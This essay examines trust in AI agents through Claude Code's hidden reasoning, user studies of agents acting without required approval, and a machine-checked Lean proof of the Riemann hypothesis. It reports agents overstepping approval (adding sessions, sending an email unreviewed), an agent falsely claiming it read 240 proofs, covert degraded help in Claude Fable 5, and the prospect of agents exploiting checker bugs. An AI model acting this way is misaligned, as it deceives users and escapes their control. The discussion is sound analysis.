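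Even developers who kept careful records could rarely have told whether the agent had got worse. If its success rate fell from 80 to 77 per cent, the drop would be only half a standard error for a developer comparing 100 tasks before the change with 100 after it. The developer would need about 2,900 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in its release notes and in a message inside the program, so LeadDev is not quite right to describe the whole decline as silent. Some people still missed the announcement. One user in an April discussion learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated that they had lost a day of work. By contrast, Anthropic did not mention the word limits in its release notes for 16 April.

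### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the problems

Anthropic could compare versions directly, but it too missed the problems in testing. It had expected medium effort to make the model only slightly less capable and misjudged how much users would mind. The word limits passed several weeks of testing. Staff found the 3 per cent drop only later, when they ran a wider set of tests and removed the instructions one line at a time.

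The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also kept the bug from appearing in most terminal sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

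This weakens the company's earlier defence of the file display, which also relied on a month of staff use. Employees who know the product well and run a different version may miss what customers notice.

Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the model's standing instructions more widely, and introduce risky changes gradually. It also said users had made it possible to find the faults by sending in specific, reproducible examples. Such examples are easier to produce when users can see the agent's actions. For instance, seeing the agent reopen a file it had just read would have given a user a better clue than seeing a count of files.

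### Hidden reasoning

Claude Code also stopped showing its reasoning by default. At the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index recorded that users could see a summary of it. In April 2026, Cherny said that a setting dated 12 February hid the reasoning because "most people don't look at it", and that skipping the summaries made the agent faster. The model reasoned as before, and users could turn the summaries back on.

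The change made the decline in quality harder to investigate, because a user reading the transcripts could not tell whether the agent had stopped reasoning or its reasoning was hidden. One user analysed stored transcripts and concluded that the depth of the agent's reasoning had fallen by about 67 per cent by late February. Cherny replied that the transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, which had probably distorted the analysis.

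Anthropic could see when Claude Code had skipped reasoning, which was hidden from users. In the discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Cherny reported reading five transcripts that a user had submitted. The agent had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Seeing that the agent had not reasoned would have given the user a useful warning.

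An agent's reasoning can be useful to read even when it doesn't include everything that influenced the agent. One developer often realised from reading it that an instruction was missing from the request. Some commenters doubted that the reasoning was worth seeing, and cited Anthropic's own finding that models often leave out what influenced them. Another developer had seen the agent write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so stopping it at every odd passage would sometimes interrupt good work.

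Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London that May. Some developers felt pushed out of programming as they watched the tool produce code for hours or days, and they objected that it no longer showed its reasoning. Others asked who was accountable when an agent worked with little supervision. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, replied that the system was "incredibly secure" and that Anthropic had provided enough controls but communicated too little.

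Wu's point about communication was reasonable, since a setting for reasoning summaries already existed. But security and better announcements don't determine who is responsible for code that nobody has followed.

Anthropic went further in June, when it published a document with Claude Fable 5 stating that the model would give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI and would not notify the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. In April, the company had written, "we never intentionally degrade our models".

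Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The policy had been public from the start, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the policy was the reason.

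### Correct results from an agent that oversteps

The complaints about Claude Code show that some people were angry, but not how much trust changed or why. An experiment can hold the results constant and vary only the agent's conduct. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) did this in September with agents that start work before anyone asks.

The study's 30 participants, 24 students and six professionals, were all familiar with AI agents. Each read four invented logs of an agent's week of tasks, such as grocery shopping or planning study sessions, and imagined being the agent's user.

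In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent on day 1 to get confirmation before adding any review session. On day 2 the agent proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On day 4 it adds another session and a reminder without asking, then reports exactly what it did. The session falls in a free slot, so nothing goes wrong.

In one of the four logs, the agent respected the user's wishes throughout. In the other three, it kept acting without the approval it needed, kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead, or mixed good and bad conduct. Every task ended with the correct result. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

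| Agent's conduct, from one rating to the next | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Respected the user's wishes both times | +0.17 |
| Respected them, then ignored them | −1.86 |
| Ignored them, then respected them | +1.27 |
| Ignored them both times | −0.44 |

When the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant wrote, "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

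The agent in the language-class log immediately told the user everything it had done, and the user could easily have deleted the session. Reporting an action honestly therefore doesn't make up for taking it without permission.

In a separate comparison, participants chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes and one that respected them but left something out. They chose the second agent 68.3 per cent of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15.0 per cent of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead. They preferred unnecessary questions to incomplete work, but many would accept incomplete work to avoid an agent that acted without approval.

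The size of the drop in trust may not carry over to real use. Participants read about someone else's calendar, and the example questionnaire repeated the user's instruction and showed the participant's previous rating, which drew attention to any change. The recovery also followed a single good action, so the study can't show whether trust would have returned after a month.

Developers who test a new agent only with AI judges might miss behaviour that users resent, and the loss of trust that follows. In simulations, Oh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preferred level of intervention only 52.4 per cent of the time, yet AI judges gave it about 4.7 out of 5 for understandability. The judges' trust ratings mostly followed how well the agent did the task.

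### Regret after delegating

In Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, published in July, people used a real agent. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech gave five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The files were invented and the email account was for testing only. After each task, the students answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

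| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to pause before sending. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went ahead.

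They argue that the students reacted because the action reached another person and could not be undone, rather than because the stakes were high. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only recommended a file and left the student to submit it.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect worse work. A version in which the agent showed a draft before sending would have separated the effect of hidden work from that of worse work, but the study did not include one. The near-universal wish for approval is stronger evidence than the drop in trust, because the email task differed from every other task by a wide margin on that measure.

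The schedule task is closer to the dispute over file names, because the agent saved an extra file, which surprised eight of the 20 students. Average trust for that task was still 3.85, about the same as for the tasks without a surprise. A small hidden action may bother people without changing their overall rating much, though the published averages don't show how those eight students rated the task.

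Neither experiment compared people's trust in the same agent with and without its file names or reasoning displayed. The experiments show that an agent's conduct can affect trust when its results are good, but they don't measure how much trust Anthropic lost by changing Claude Code's display.

### Whether users left

Neither Anthropic nor its critics appear to have published figures showing that users left over the hidden file names, the decline in quality or the hidden reasoning. Forum comments are no substitute, because satisfied users have little reason to join a thread of complaints, and people who have left may not bother to post.

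The available signs suggest that people kept relying heavily on Claude Code despite their unease. Most users kept the medium effort setting even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it, though they may have been content with it or may never have connected it with their results. At Anthropic's London event in May, almost half the audience indicated that they had submitted a code change written entirely by Claude in the past week. Most of those people had not read the code, according to *Anthropic's Code with Claude Unveils the Future of Agentic Coding*. However, an audience at a company's own event is likely to include its keenest customers.

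People can also trust an agent less without abandoning it. Of the 20 students who used OpenClaw, 18 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, yet none ruled out using it. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. Such a loss of trust would be visible in the work people hand over to the agent but not in the number of subscribers.

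## Proofs that are checked but cannot be read

Some programmers wanted Claude Code's file names back because they had no quick way to tell whether the finished work was right. Mathematicians sometimes have a way to tell, because a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof even if nobody has read it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in the language Lean.

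Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a known estimate by not much more than √x.

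### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

In Lean, every object has a type, and a statement is a type whose members are its proofs. Suppose a library contains a function that turns any proof that n is divisible by 4 into a proof that n is even. Given a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, it returns a proof that 12 is even. The checker only has to confirm that the input has the type the function requires. If the input is instead a proof that 10 is divisible by 5, the types don't match and the checker rejects the step. A long proof consists of an enormous number of such steps, nested inside one another.

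Checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker verified the full exported proof in under 28 minutes. The result of the check does not depend on how the proof was found or whether a human or a machine wrote it.

### What a reader still has to trust

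Lean leaves the final check to a small program, the kernel. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of bugs in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

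Lean's users guard against bugs in a checker by running several written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. A program had to check that proof too, so readers still have to trust something, but far less than 17 million lines.

The reader also has to accept the axioms, the statements Lean takes as true without proof. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, these are that two statements that imply each other are equal, that one can pick a member of any non-empty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as the same. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader would notice if an author had added the conclusion as an extra assumption.

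The formal statement of the theorem is the easiest thing to get wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, and failed attempts would probably expose the mistake.

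A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass the check. In October, OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 mathematical results, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have been misled.

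The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case, because its formal statement is short and Alpöge and Claude could not have tailored it to their argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement 16 months before their proof appeared. By contrast, the company Axiom Math used about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions to formally state another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups.

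### What people verified

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library, and experts review what goes into it. The communities worked through four questions that Buzzard had published the week before.

| What could have gone wrong | How people ruled it out |
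|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it, and their computers produced the same raw proof file |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
| The proof exploits a bug or hides malicious code | Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted an inert copy of the proof |

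This certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function. Rubinstein checked all five of the code's main theorems on computers at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five main theorems depend.

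Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code. Claude also found the proof, and agents often misreport their own work, so readers need a way to confirm the result without relying on Claude's report. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, because Rubinstein published the scripts and a log that includes the problems along the way.

### The shorter version

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that the statements were unchanged and that six checkers accepted the new proof.

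The rewrite barely changed the grounds for believing the theorem, which were already about as strong as they could be, but it made studying the code more realistic for a person. Short code isn't always clear, though, and the team also published an edition for readers that is four times as long, at about 300,000 lines.

Some of the proof's original length had little to do with the mathematics. Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the proof is unnecessary.

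Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

Even a finished guide to the Riemann proof would not be as certain as the code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. A guide to the Riemann proof could also be plausible but unfaithful to the code, just as an agent's explanation of its own decision can be plausible but unfaithful to how it made that decision.

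### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians accept the result, but many are dissatisfied with it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available and expects distilling the ideas to take years.

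The mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls belief in a Lean certificate "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), written a week before Alpöge's release. He believes such results but does not claim to know them unless he has studied the argument. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, likewise value a proof because a mathematician can in principle check it without trusting anyone else.

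The charge of appealing to authority is partly fair. Unlike an expert's opinion, the checkers can be rerun by anyone, but few people can judge whether they are sound. De Toffoli and Duede also concede that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician's human-written 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The unreadable proof was better evidence of whether the hypothesis is true.

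A proof that mathematicians cannot read gives them nothing to build on. Terence Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which continues until a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Anyone who hopes to adapt the method to another problem needs this digestion, though an engineer who only needs the theorem does not.

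### Whether reliability is enough for trust

The Riemann proof seems to support the view that people can trust an opaque system if it is reliable enough. Some researchers hold that people cannot have calibrated trust in a system that nobody understands, but the proof is a counterexample, at least for trust in a single result.

But mathematicians did not accept the proof because Claude had a good record. Suppose an author makes a mistake in only one declaration in a million. A proof that depends on 1,484,729 declarations would still contain at least one mistake with probability

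1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,484,729 ≈ 0.77

No realistic track record could have justified believing the proof without checking it. People trust it because programs checked every step, and they trust those programs partly because the code is open and several people have written their own versions. The author doesn't need to reveal how they produced the proof, as long as others can inspect how it was checked.

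The broader argument for trusting opaque systems is that we trust many surgeons and soldiers without being able to see into their minds, so trust cannot require transparency. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026) adds a comparison with working dogs. A handler doesn't know what a dog is thinking but learns what it can do, and remains responsible for what happens. The paper recommends starting from the same relationship with opaque AI in medicine and war.

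Comparing agents with people leaves out much of what supports trust between people. A surgeon can answer questions, has completed a known course of training and can lose her licence. Patients also have a lifetime's experience of how people fail. They have much less experience of how agents fail. For example, an agent can write capable code and then falsely report that it read 240 proofs when it opened only one.

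*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of explanation. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in that paper, describe explaining as a search. The explainer has a network of N concepts and must find one that the listener shares, then build a path from it to the new idea. If K of the concepts are shared and every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

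N / (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts, this is 100 attempts if the two people share nine of them and ten attempts if they share 99.

Neither person knows K, the number of concepts they share, and each failed attempt lowers their estimate of it. Suppose there are ten concepts to try, and they think it equally likely that they share five or none. The first attempt has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one failure, the chance for the next attempt is about 19 per cent, and after two, 11 per cent. If success gains them 10 points and each attempt loses them 2, they should stop after one failure, even if half the concepts would have worked. Explanation can therefore fail between two honest, rational people who communicate perfectly, and the listener then has to trust the explainer or do without the knowledge.

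This shows only that finding an explanation can take longer than the time available; one may still exist. Doctors may have ten minutes with a patient, while mathematicians can spend years on the Riemann proof. Truong and colleagues themselves call trust an inferior substitute, because people who accept something on trust cannot easily adapt it or teach it to others. They also warn that a language model's glib explanations could win people's trust and lead them to ask for fewer real ones.

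### What reliability leaves out

A good record justifies reliance, but trust can involve more than reliance. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* separates performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles every time without taking nearby civilians into account. A reliability test could count civilian deaths as failures, but it would miss harms that nobody thought to measure, and an opaque system gives people little help in finding those.

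Reliability also does little for a person whose case went wrong. If a hiring agent handles 99 per cent of applications correctly, the applicant with eleven years of experience still cannot tell whether she is in the other 1 per cent. If she were told that the agent had recorded one year instead of eleven, she could contest the decision, as European law sometimes entitles her to do. She doesn't need a complete account of the model's reasoning for this, so the limits that Truong and colleagues describe need not stop her.

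### What a clean record can establish

Most of an agent's work has no equivalent of Lean. A program can check that the hiring agent opened all 400 files and added up its scores correctly. But nobody has formally defined what it means to choose the ten best applicants, so no program can check the whole task, and confidence has to come from trials.

Suppose the agent assesses 300 applications without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

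(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Expected mistakes in 400 applications at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

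The true failure rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot show that. The upper limit they give is also valid only if someone would have noticed every failure, including every rejection of a good applicant.

The bound holds only for tasks like those in the trials. Running one application 300 times shows only how consistently the agent handles that application. An update to the model or its instructions can make the old record irrelevant, as Claude Code's users found in the spring. But a proof that the checkers have accepted stays correct whatever happens to the model that wrote it.

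A clean overall record can also be weak evidence about a small group. If only 15 of the 300 applicants had foreign degrees, their failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent by the same calculation. The employer would need about 300 clean trials of applicants with foreign degrees to lower that limit to 1 per cent.
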